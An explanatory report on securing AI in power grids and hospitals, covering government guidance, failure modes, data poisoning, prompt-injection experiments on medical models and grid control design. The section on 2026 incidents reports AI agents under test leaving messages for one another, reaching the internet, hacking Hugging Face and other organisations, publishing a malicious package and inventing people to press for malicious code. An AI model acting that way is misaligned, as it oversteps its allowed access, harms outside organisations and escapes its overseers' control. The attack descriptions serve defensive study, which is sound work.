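# Secure-by-design AI in power grids and hospitals, and fallback planning for clinical AI

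## What does "secure by design" mean for AI in power grids and hospitals?

Secure by design means that the maker of a technology treats security as a requirement from the first design decision and takes responsibility for it, instead of leaving customers to protect themselves. Government cybersecurity agencies set out the approach for software in 2023 and wrote a version for AI later that year. It matters most where a fault can hurt people. Electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and spot equipment that is about to fail, and a bad output can contribute to a blackout. Hospitals use it to pick urgent scans out of a queue, and a bad output can contribute to a missed diagnosis.

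Power grids and hospitals are both critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. The US legal definition is similar, and appears in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. US policy applies the definition to 16 sectors, including energy and health care. A grid depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as the switches in a substation. Hospitals also have some OT, in the equipment that runs their ventilation and backup power, but their diagnostic AI works mostly on images and patient records.

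### Security, safety and the off switch

According to MITRE, the US standards agency NIST considers an AI system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. This means outsiders cannot read the data, nobody can tamper with the system, and it works when people need it. Functional safety, by contrast, is the protection of people and property from physical harm caused by malfunctioning equipment. A transformer that catches fire because of a wrong setting is a safety failure even if no attacker was involved.

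Organisations often have trouble distinguishing AI safety from AI security. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure that this ambiguity was a substantial obstacle to managing the risk. Many organisations did not know how to use NIST's AI risk framework alongside its older cybersecurity framework.

Security and safety usually require the same measures, but they conflict when something has already gone wrong and the quickest way to protect a system is to switch it off. Suppose a grid operator finds an intruder on the network that carries substation readings to the control room, where an AI system uses them to advise on routing power. Cutting the connection locks the intruder out, but it also stops the readings, and a line may overload before a crew can drive out to inspect it.

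Or suppose that a hospital learns that hackers have broken into the company whose software checks incoming head scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. Disconnecting the software protects patient data, but radiologists then read the scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed may wait behind a dozen people with headaches. Both cases are hypothetical, but this kind of harm has happened. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), opens with breaches that led hospitals to cancel surgeries and divert patients.

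Part of the conflict is within security itself, which includes both availability and confidentiality. Disconnecting an AI system gives up availability to protect confidentiality. The choice is much easier if there is a fallback, a manual or automatic method that takes over the task when the AI is disconnected. The grid operator might send crews to the main substations and run its lines well below their limits. The hospital might call in a second radiologist and have emergency doctors phone in their urgent cases. Both would then be in a degraded mode, a planned way to keep working at reduced speed, volume or accuracy while a system is down or unreliable. Rehearsing this lets an organisation disconnect a suspect system early, with less temptation to leave it running and hope nothing goes wrong.

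### From patching to design

The secure-by-design movement began as a complaint about ordinary software. Makers shipped products, waited for flaws to emerge, then left customers to install the fixes at their own expense, a pattern CISA calls a "vicious cycle". In a speech on 27 February 2023, the agency's director, Jen Easterly, argued that insecurity had become normal, that users bore the burden of reducing risk, and that this had to change. CISA published its first set of principles on 13 April, according to SecurityWeek. In October it released a fuller edition, which it said incorporated comments from hundreds of individuals, companies and non-profits and had been signed by eight more foreign agencies.

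Under the October text, a product is secure by design if its maker has built it in a way that "reasonably protects" against intruders getting into devices, data and connected infrastructure. The adverb is deliberate. CISA and its partners concede that such products will go on having vulnerabilities and may cost more to develop, though they expect makers to save on maintenance and patching later. They ask three things of a manufacturer:

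- It should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes.
- It should practise "radical transparency and accountability", for instance by publishing complete and accurate records of the flaws in its products.
- Its top executives should make security a business priority, with the organisation to match.

Secure by design includes secure by default, which means that a product arrives with its protective settings already on, at no extra charge, just as a new car comes with seatbelts.

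The October edition states that the principles apply to AI, though some of the practices under them need adjusting. Those adjustments came on 27 November 2023, when the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and its counterparts in 17 other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA. The guidelines cover machine learning (software that finds patterns in data without a programmer writing the rules) and address four stages of a system's life. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples.

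| Stage | What NCSC and CISA ask of the provider | What this might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Confirm that AI suits the task; work out the consequences if an AI component misbehaves or falls to an attacker; restrict the actions it can trigger, with non-AI fail-safes if necessary | A substation controller that rejects any AI command outside the line's rated limits |
| Secure development | Check suppliers; document data, models and prompts; stand ready to move critical systems to an alternative if security falls short | A supplier of scan-reading software that can state where its training images came from |
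| Secure deployment | Guard the model against theft and tampering; test its security before release; prepare for incidents | A hospital server that verifies a model file's digital fingerprint before loading it |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Watch for sudden and gradual changes in behaviour; log inputs; treat a major update like a new version | A new demand forecaster that runs beside the old one for a month before operators rely on it |

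Most of the responsibility falls on the provider, because an AI product often contains models, data and online services from several other companies, and a buyer seldom has the visibility or expertise to judge them all. If a provider cannot remove a risk, NCSC and CISA want it to tell the buyer about that risk and how to use the product securely. They also want everyone to treat AI security risks as critical wherever a compromise could cause tangible or widespread physical damage, as it could in many grid and hospital operations.

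These recommendations are voluntary. In 2023, MITRE reviewed ten years of voluntary cybersecurity guidance for US infrastructure and found that it had not produced even a common minimum of good practice. The sectors that had made the most progress were largely those with a history of security regulation, such as electricity. Some secure-by-design requirements are now legally binding, and in 2025 CISA and partner agencies added joint guidance on AI in operational technology.

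### What AI adds to ordinary software security

An AI system is still software, so a stolen password or an unpatched server can compromise it like any other. In a conventional program, someone wrote the rule that produced a given result, so an engineer can in principle find the faulty line and correct it, whereas a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. As NCSC and CISA put it, "training data defines system behaviour", so a person who can alter the data can change what the system does without touching its code. Some familiar remedies are also less effective. Software makers can eliminate whole classes of flaw by moving to a safer programming language, as CISA urges, but no programming language removes a false pattern that a model has learned from its training scans.

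The outputs can also be hard to explain. A large model combines a huge number of learned values into one score, without giving reasons that a radiologist or control-room engineer could check. That makes it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary error, and harder for the person in charge to know when to overrule the model. NCSC and CISA suggest that simpler, more transparent models may sometimes be the better choice. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the task. It is probably small when forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, and possibly large when looking for a small bleed on a scan.

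Retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere, whereas a conventional security patch should close a hole and leave everything else as it was. A retrained model may be more accurate on average but worse for one group of patients. The same can happen after a change to a language model's prompt, the written instructions that steer it. Under the guidelines, providers should include automatic updates by default, because slow patching leaves holes open. They should also test major changes as they would a new version and help users evaluate them. These recommendations are in tension for both sectors. A hospital or grid operator that accepts every update immediately gets the patches quickly, but its AI may behave differently from one day to the next.

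Medical regulators face the same difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), whereas AI devices are expected to change over their lives. Generative AI, which produces text or images, makes this approach even harder to apply. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how to regulate it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) highlights concerns including outputs that vary and devices that evolve when someone changes the underlying model, the prompts or the guardrails.

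### Where AI is in use

For hospitals, the FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised since 1995. The Congressional Research Service put the total at about 1,450 in June 2026, and Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* put it at 1,614 by September. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of those, roughly three in four, and the heart and blood vessels for another 154. The FDA authorised 80 such devices in 2019 and 335 in 2025. None of the listed devices uses generative AI.

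The list shows what companies may sell, not what hospitals use. It also leaves out a lot of hospital AI, because Congress has excluded some software from the legal definition of a device. The exclusions cover electronic patient records, some tools that advise clinicians, and administrative software, such as programs that schedule appointments or only help with paperwork.

In the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, 71% of nonfederal US acute-care hospitals reported using predictive AI within the patient record, up from 66% a year earlier. These tools typically produce a risk score, such as an estimate of how likely an inpatient is to deteriorate. They were used by 86% of hospitals that belong to a larger group and 37% of independent ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals in the same survey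 used generative AI, which can draft clinical notes, and a further 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year.

More recent evidence is weaker. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that a market-research firm polled executives at 120 US health systems in 2026 and found 75% using at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The sample is small, and the poll counts health systems while the association counted hospitals, so the two surveys can't be read as one trend.

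Grids have no equivalent of the FDA list, but the main uses of AI there are well known: forecasting demand, predicting which equipment needs maintenance, monitoring the network and supporting operators' decisions. CSET points out that infrastructure companies have relied for years on AI that predicts and detects anomalies, while generative AI and agents, which carry out actions after a user's request, are new. In 2023 MITRE described AI in critical infrastructure as generally either a component of an engineered system or an aid to a human, and treated autonomous operation as a separate category. It is much harder to establish how far grid operators have since let AI control equipment directly.

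On 3 December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Load-Bearing*, the most recent warning on the subject. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the American grid and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a cybersecurity problem they are still struggling with. They expect the stakes to be higher this time. A failed AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off the power, whereas a failed model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert.

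Pendleton and colleagues note that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run, so a fault in the grid could disable tools that operators need to repair it. They also note that as AI replaces staff, fewer people remain who could step in if it fails. They therefore want safeguards built in now, before reversing course becomes too expensive.

The argument about timing is persuasive, since the 2023 guidance set out to avoid adding security to a finished system. The claim that adoption is outrunning safeguards is harder to test, because infrastructure operators have no widely adopted method for tracking either. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, an ongoing project with the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses the limited visibility of where operators deploy AI, how dependent they have become on it and whether they could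 recover if it failed. The researchers are combining desk research with interviews, surveys and workshops, chiefly in energy and water, to build a set of indicators. These will separate how exposed a sector is to AI, where its fragility comes from (for example, reliance on a few vendors or staff who have lost the skill to do the job by hand) and how mature its protective measures are.

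## How do these AI systems fail, and how are they attacked?

Staff can switch to a fallback only if they know something is wrong, so it makes sense to sort failures by what the operator sees. A loss of service is obvious, because the demand forecast doesn't arrive or the radiologist's list is no longer in order of urgency. In a visible malfunction, the system still runs, but its outputs are plainly absurd, such as a forecast of negative demand. In a silent failure, the system gives wrong outputs without any alarm.

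Silent failures are usually the most dangerous. Suppose software that checks head scans for bleeding begins to miss twice as many bleeds as before. It still catches most of them, and a radiologist who sees only a few bleeds a week has little reason to suspect a fault. The fault could continue for months, whereas an outage might delay a day's scans.

The same symptom can have several causes:

- **Outage:** the AI stops, or something it depends on does, such as the network or a supplier's server.
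- **Model drift:** accuracy falls as real conditions move away from the data on which the model was trained. A demand forecaster drifts as households install solar panels.
- **Bad input data:** the model is sound, but a sensor is faulty or someone has mislabelled a scan.
- **Faulty update:** a new version of the model, its software or its prompt introduces an error.
- **Compromise:** someone deliberately interferes with the system's data, model, software or instructions.

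Each of these can produce every kind of failure, as the hypothetical examples below illustrate.

| Cause | Loss of service | Visible malfunction | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The supplier's server goes down and no scan gets a priority | Half the scans in the queue have a score and the rest are blank | The weather feed stops, and the demand forecaster keeps reusing yesterday's temperatures |
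| Model drift | Nurses switch off an alert after months of worsening false alarms | Forecasts miss the evening peak by a wide margin | A scan reader misses more bleeds as the hospital replaces its scanners one by one |
| Bad input data | The software rejects files in an unfamiliar format | A dead sensor reports zero, and the AI advises routing power around a healthy line | A sensor reads a few degrees low, so an overheating transformer looks normal |
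| Faulty update | The new version crashes when it starts | The new version marks every patient as high risk | The new version is better on average but worse on children's scans |
| Compromise | Ransomware locks the server | Clumsy tampering produces nonsense | Corrupted training data makes the model overlook one kind of tumour |

The symptoms alone often don't show whether an AI system was attacked or failed by accident. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), from a coalition of US health care organisations, lists drift beside deliberate attacks among the cyber risks specific to AI. This is sensible, since a hospital may have to take a model out of use before it knows which of the two caused the problem. Hospitals also have to plan separate checks to detect silent failures.

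### How attackers interfere with a model

An attacker can disable an AI system without knowing anything about AI, by locking its server or stealing an administrator's password. Data poisoning, manipulated inputs, prompt injection and supply-chain tampering are more specific to AI. These attacks require different kinds of access, and the access required largely determines which control is useful.

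**Data poisoning** means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later gives wrong outputs. If a hospital trains a model on its own records, an attacker must be able to change those records or their labels. The usual control is to limit who can make such changes and log each one. A language model that learns from the open web is more exposed, because an attacker may only have to publish a page and wait for a developer to collect it. The developer's best control is to record where the text came from and favour sources that people have vetted. Attackers can also poison the data used for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller specialist dataset. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports tests of medical language models against both this kind of poisoning and malicious prompts.

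Attackers who use **manipulated inputs** alter the data a model examines, not the model itself. A model reads a scan as numbers, and changing them too slightly for a radiologist to notice can sometimes change the result from "tumour" to "no tumour". In a power grid, an attacker can submit false meter readings that each look plausible. The attacker has to get between the scanner or sensor and the model, and usually needs a copy of the model or many attempts. Authenticating the data, so that the receiving system rejects anything altered in transit, stops most outsiders. It doesn't stop an insider who can edit the original, which is a reason to compare important readings with a second, independent measurement.

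**Prompt injection** changes what a language model does by hiding instructions in material it reads. It works because the model receives its real instructions and this material together and can't reliably tell them apart. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. Hospitals receive many images and letters from outside, and a line of text in one of them may be enough. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), a framework for overseeing clinical language models, rates this risk as often more pressing than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. It recommends checking the origin of retrieved content and handling it in isolation. Neither measure is completely reliable. Limiting the tool's permissions is more dependable, because a hidden instruction can't make an assistant prescribe a drug or open a switch if it lacks the permissions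 to do so.

**Supply-chain tampering** means altering a model, or the software around it, before it reaches the buyer. The attacker needs access to a supplier, an update channel or a public library from which developers download components. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), a case study in breast cancer, points out that clinical researchers often build on models that others have shared, so one poisoned model could affect many projects. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) showed that altering the facts stored in a model can make it repeat false medical claims. If the supplier signs its files digitally and the buyer checks the signature, a swapped file won't install. A signature doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the supplier signed, so buyers also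 need to know what their suppliers rely on.

### Experiments on medical AI

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured how little false text it takes to corrupt a model. They used The Pile, a popular collection of training text that combines moderated sources, such as medical abstracts, with pages from the open web. They had a commercial chatbot write 50,000 fake medical articles for less than $100, replaced some of the genuine text with fake text, and trained language models from scratch on the result. They reviewed hundreds of passages from the poisoned and clean models by hand.

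Replacing 0.001% of a language model's training tokens (the word fragments it processes) with text from fake articles made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. In the largest training runs, of about 105 billion tokens, that would be roughly 1,700 fake articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of these risks, gives the increase in harmful answers as 4.8%. The increase is modest, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, some of which use questions from medical exams. A hospital that chose a model by its test scores would therefore not learn from them that it had been poisoned.

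Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, but about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. The experiment has two important limits. The models were tiny by current standards, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters (learned values). The team also put the fake articles directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering the developer uses.

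Prompt injection has had larger effects. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave 18 images with visible, confirmed cancers, including CT scans, tissue slides and photographs of skin, to four general-purpose models that read both images and text. They made 594 attempts to get the models to report the organ as healthy. The instruction was sometimes in the text of the request and sometimes in the image itself, where it could be so small or faint that a doctor would easily overlook it.

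Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on somewhat newer models in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used 100 short clips of surgical video and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a gauze sponge. The table gives the error rates in both studies. An error is a missed tumour for the cancer images, and any wrong answer while misleading text stays on screen throughout for the surgical clips.

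| Task | Model | Errors without injection | Errors with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer images (Clusmann and colleagues) | Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| | GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| | Reka Core | 41% | 92% |
| Surgical video (Zhang and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 78% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 50% |
| | o4-mini-high | 35% | 76% |
| | Qwen 2.5-VL | 30% | 84% |

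Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant and occasionally warned that the text on the video looked inconsistent, but it still got half the answers wrong. Its error rate was below 30% when the text appeared only briefly, near the start or end of a clip. The manipulation also worked in the opposite direction. In clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL correctly reported none 70% of the time, but only 3% of the time when false on-screen text indicated bleeding.

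Simple defences gave uneven results. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer. Separately, they instructed the models to behave ethically. Neither measure worked for three of the four models, but the ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Zhang and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about bleeding, which made Qwen 2.5-VL more accurate under attack but made o4-mini-high less accurate.

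These figures don't measure the failure rate of hospital AI. The attacks were simulated, and all eight models were general-purpose and are now out of date. Even without an attack, they missed too many obvious tumours for any hospital to rely on them alone. None of the devices on the FDA's list uses generative AI. Written instructions can't hijack an image classifier that doesn't follow them or a demand forecaster that takes in only numbers, but both remain open to poisoning and manipulated inputs.

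In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial language models. Injected instructions succeeded in 94.4% of all trials and in 91.7% of trials of the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide during pregnancy. These results apply most directly to tools that draft notes or give advice in words.

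### Attacks in service

All of these experiments took place in a laboratory. There is no well-known case of a confirmed attack on a diagnostic or grid-control model in service. There is even less evidence about grids, because the measurements above are all medical.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the systems are safe. CSET found at its workshop that infrastructure companies have established channels for sharing news of ordinary cyberattacks but none for AI incidents, and it isn't clear which AI incidents they should report. A successful silent attack would also be hard to recognise. A hospital that discovered a run of missed tumours might reasonably blame drift and retrain the model without recording an attack.

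Attackers may also have had easier options. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists recent Australian data breaches. One at an electronic prescription service exposed information on about 12.9 million people, and another at the energy company Origin exposed the bank or card details of around 900,000 current and former customers. Stolen records can be sold, but a corrupted tumour detector has no obvious buyer. That leaves blackmailers, malicious insiders and hostile states, all of whom Clusmann and colleagues name as possible attackers. Such attacks are probably rare so far, but nobody knows how many there have been, and a hostile state might hold one back for a crisis.

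### The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, although nobody had told them to attack those targets. None of the disclosed break-ins involved a diagnostic or grid-control model, but they show what an attacker with a comparable agent could attempt.

The most serious incident took place in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards reduced. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these began leaving messages for one another on an internal server and found a way onto the internet. They looked for answers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They used previously unknown flaws to run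 their own code on dozens of its servers, and took credentials and some private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Supply-chain tampering requires this sort of access, and many AI developers use the platform.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models got into three real organisations, the earliest in April. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. One agent scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a way into a company's application. Another published a malicious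 software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that scans such packages for malware.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during tests run by the same outside evaluator. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. The newest of the three Anthropic models did the same, but the oldest continued its attack.

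The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July, in a test with internet access deliberately on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. Ordinary code review stopped the attempt when a human maintainer refused, though AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases.

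On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a health agency's statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. The agency was unaware of the breach until its security team noticed the email a day and a half later, nearly three months after the intrusion. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed their intruders either. Organisations that miss a break-in to their own servers could easily miss a subtle change to a model's outputs too.

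The conditions were unusual because developers had removed safeguards that their public products have. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But criminals would also prefer models without those safeguards, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Most of the break-ins relied on weak passwords, exposed credentials and similar lapses, which any organisation can fix. Lapses that went unnoticed for years are now more likely to be found, because an agent can cheaply and tirelessly try thousands of possible ways in.

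In the electricity industry magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, urges infrastructure operators to treat the incidents as near-misses. He argues that AI can now find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an intrusion and recover. "Near-miss" is a little strong for grids, because no agent is known to have reached equipment that controls power, and a well-separated control network is harder to enter than a public website. But his point about speed holds for any grid operator or hospital with systems exposed to the internet.

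Simonovich recommends that operators install patches faster and more often, and expects suppliers to abandon many older products instead of fixing them. For AI systems, faster patching leaves less time to check whether an update has introduced a silent failure.

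## How can AI be built into a power grid so that its failures stay contained?

Grid operators can't prevent every silent failure or break-in, so they have to limit the damage any one of them can do. Much of this depends on what engineers decide before installation about where the AI goes in the control system and what it has permission to change.

### Where AI fits in a control system

Engineers often describe industrial control systems using the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s. It sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process, with sensors and switches at the bottom and office computers at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, gives AI uses for each level. The table adds typical grid equipment.

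| Purdue level | Equipment in a power grid | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Voltage sensors, circuit breakers | These supply the readings that models learn from |
| 1: local controllers | The device that operates a breaker or adjusts a transformer | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software for watching one substation or plant | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert an operator |
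| 3: site-wide supervision | Regional monitoring systems, and the database of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, billing and office systems | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of data exported from below |

Readings travel up through the levels and commands travel down. A company can put a barrier at each boundary, so an intruder who gets into the office email must still cross several more to reach a breaker. The strongest barrier is usually between levels 3 and 4, where many companies place a buffer network that both sides can reach but neither can pass straight through.

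Most AI at the lower levels is predictive machine learning. Language models are generally used on the business side, and ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas grid operator, still classes them as an emerging technique. The level affects how quickly a failure takes effect and how far it spreads. A bad model in a local controller can act within a fraction of a second, but on only one piece of equipment, while a bad demand forecast at level 3 can affect a whole region, though operators may have hours to notice.

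Some new equipment weakens this separation. Manufacturers have begun to build AI into field devices, and CISA warns that this AI may need an internet connection to work. A level 1 controller that connects directly to its manufacturer's servers bypasses every barrier above it, which is one reason to ask suppliers for a version that works without internet access.

### Reading, advising and acting

The harm an AI system can do depends even more on its authority. It may only read data, it may advise an operator, or it may change settings itself. The examples below are hypothetical.

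| Authority | Example | Effect of a silent failure | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads data | A model estimates transformer wear for an annual report | The company replaces the wrong units | The model has no route back into the control system |
| Advises | Software suggests rerouting power around a busy line | An operator may follow bad advice | The operator checks it against independent readings |
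| Acts | Software sets the output of a large battery | The battery does the wrong thing immediately | Fixed limits, and another controller that can take over |

An AI system's place in these categories can change with how people or other programs use its output. A forecasting model only reads data, but if another program uses its forecast to schedule power stations automatically, the model in effect controls them. An advisory system also gains control if operators get 200 suggestions a shift and approve them all. To catch the first problem, CISA recommends that operators list their AI components and any other components that rely on them.

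An AI system that only reads data can also be a security risk. Network diagrams and equipment settings are valuable to an attacker planning a blackout, so a training database that collects them in one place is too. CISA adds that a model may retain readings from its training data that would normally be short-lived.

The industry hasn't agreed on how much authority AI should have for each job. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems. In August 2026, the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI (2026), announced a project called SAFERai.power that will define autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use. It will also produce an open-source assessment tool and templates for suppliers and utilities to record their evidence.

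T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists several of the largest US utilities among the project's founding members, along with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards. The project's framework is not itself a NERC standard. NERC does have binding security standards, but Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) notes that these may be hard to meet when a model changes often. It also found that no state utility commission had addressed AI in utility operations by August 2026. For now, each US utility largely decides for itself how much authority to give its AI.

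### The joint guidance as engineering

CISA and its partners want operators to ask first whether an established tool would do the job. In their fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company writes down its criteria for success, including a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's capacity. These criteria are useful because they give the company grounds to abandon the AI if it fails to meet them.

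If the AI goes ahead, the guidance favors designs in which **the control network pushes data out**. Suppose a utility wants a cloud service to look for failing transformers. A computer inside the substation network can send copies of the readings to a buffer outside, where the service collects them. The service then doesn't need a login to the network, which anyone who broke into the service could use. If the transfer hardware is one-way, meaning it physically can't carry data in the other direction, even a fully compromised service has no path back into the network.

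This arrangement suits AI that only reads data or gives advice, because a person can bring its recommendations back through the company's normal process for approving changes. It doesn't ensure that the recommendations are correct. It can't work for AI that acts, because that AI has to send commands in.

AI that controls grid equipment needs **safe operating bounds**, such as a line's rated limits, which a controller enforces whatever the AI commands. These bounds also help reveal drift. If a model starts hitting its limits every afternoon, the model or its surroundings have probably changed. CISA expects that anomaly detection may replace fixed limits as operators gain experience. That could catch subtler faults, but a learned anomaly detector can drift too, so operators would be wise to keep the fixed limits as a backup.

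CISA also recommends giving the AI **its own identity in the logs**, separate from those of staff and ordinary machines. If the AI shares an operator's account, an investigator can't tell which of them opened a breaker. A separate account also lets the company revoke the AI's access without locking anyone else out. The logs should include the AI's inputs as well as its outputs, since a bad command may have been a reasonable response to a false reading.

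**Testing happens in stages.** Engineers begin with cheap, rough simulations that quickly reveal obvious faults. They then move to realistic equipment that isn't in service. In one such test, called hardware in the loop, a real controller receives simulated voltages and currents and responds as if it were in a substation. This can expose problems that a purely software simulation may miss, such as a command that arrives half a second late. The AI should go into the live system only after these tests, for further testing.

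In April 2026 the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, a shared facility where utilities and suppliers can upload a model and subject it to simulated attacks. The testbed then estimates how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak data, and how it performs when something has been compromised. Users can also see how much more robust one model is than another.

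The launch announcement contains no measurements of any model, so the testbed doesn't yet help an outsider judge how well grid AI resists attack. CESER's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes the wider programme, which also covers defence against AI-enabled attacks and the use of AI to detect intruders. CESER plans to expand the testbed under its strategy for 2026 to 2030. Good scores would be only partial evidence of safety, because a robust model can still do harm if an engineer connects it badly.

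Once the AI is in service, the operator needs **thresholds for reverting to conventional automation** and **a way to bypass the AI**. A utility might decide, for instance, to return to its old statistical forecast if the AI forecast is off by more than 5% for three hours in a row. The bypass shouldn't depend on the same server, network or supplier as the AI, because it has to work when the AI fails. CISA wants operators to add these new failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, so that the person on shift finds the instructions in the usual place.

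The guidance's firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. CISA's main reason is that a language model can produce a plausible falsehood and an operator may act on it. Models have improved since December 2025, which weakens that argument somewhat, but other reasons still apply. Developers usually build randomness into the outputs, so the same readings may produce different answers. A model that reads outside text is also open to prompt injection, and engineers cannot verify a model of that size the way they would a conventional safety controller. A language model can still summarise maintenance logs on the business network, where people have time to catch its mistakes.

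The document states that none of this is required. It also gives few numbers, and CISA tells operators to set thresholds without giving a method for choosing them. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT. The document is a good checklist for a utility that already has capable engineers, but it is less useful to a small utility without them.

### Why an accurate model can give mostly false alarms

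CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms a model raises with the number of real problems. Suppose a utility's model checks each of 1,000 transformers daily, and one in 10,000 of these checks (device-days) falls shortly before a failure. The model has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95% of the device-days that fall shortly before a failure, and 99% specificity, so it raises no alarm on 99% of the others.

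Each day the utility has 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 transformers about to fail, and the model flags 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 of them. The other 999.9 are healthy, and the model wrongly flags 1% of those, or about 10. The control room therefore gets roughly ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten or eleven days, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

Most people would call this model accurate, and it may still be useful. If each alarm takes an engineer five minutes to check on a graph, ten a day is less than an hour's work, and preventing a single transformer fire could pay for years of it. If each alarm sends a crew on a two-hour drive, the utility will probably stop sending them. Even if the model is good enough to advise engineers, it is nowhere near good enough to act on its own. Letting it disconnect any transformer it flags would be the worst design, because it would take ten healthy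 units out of service every day.

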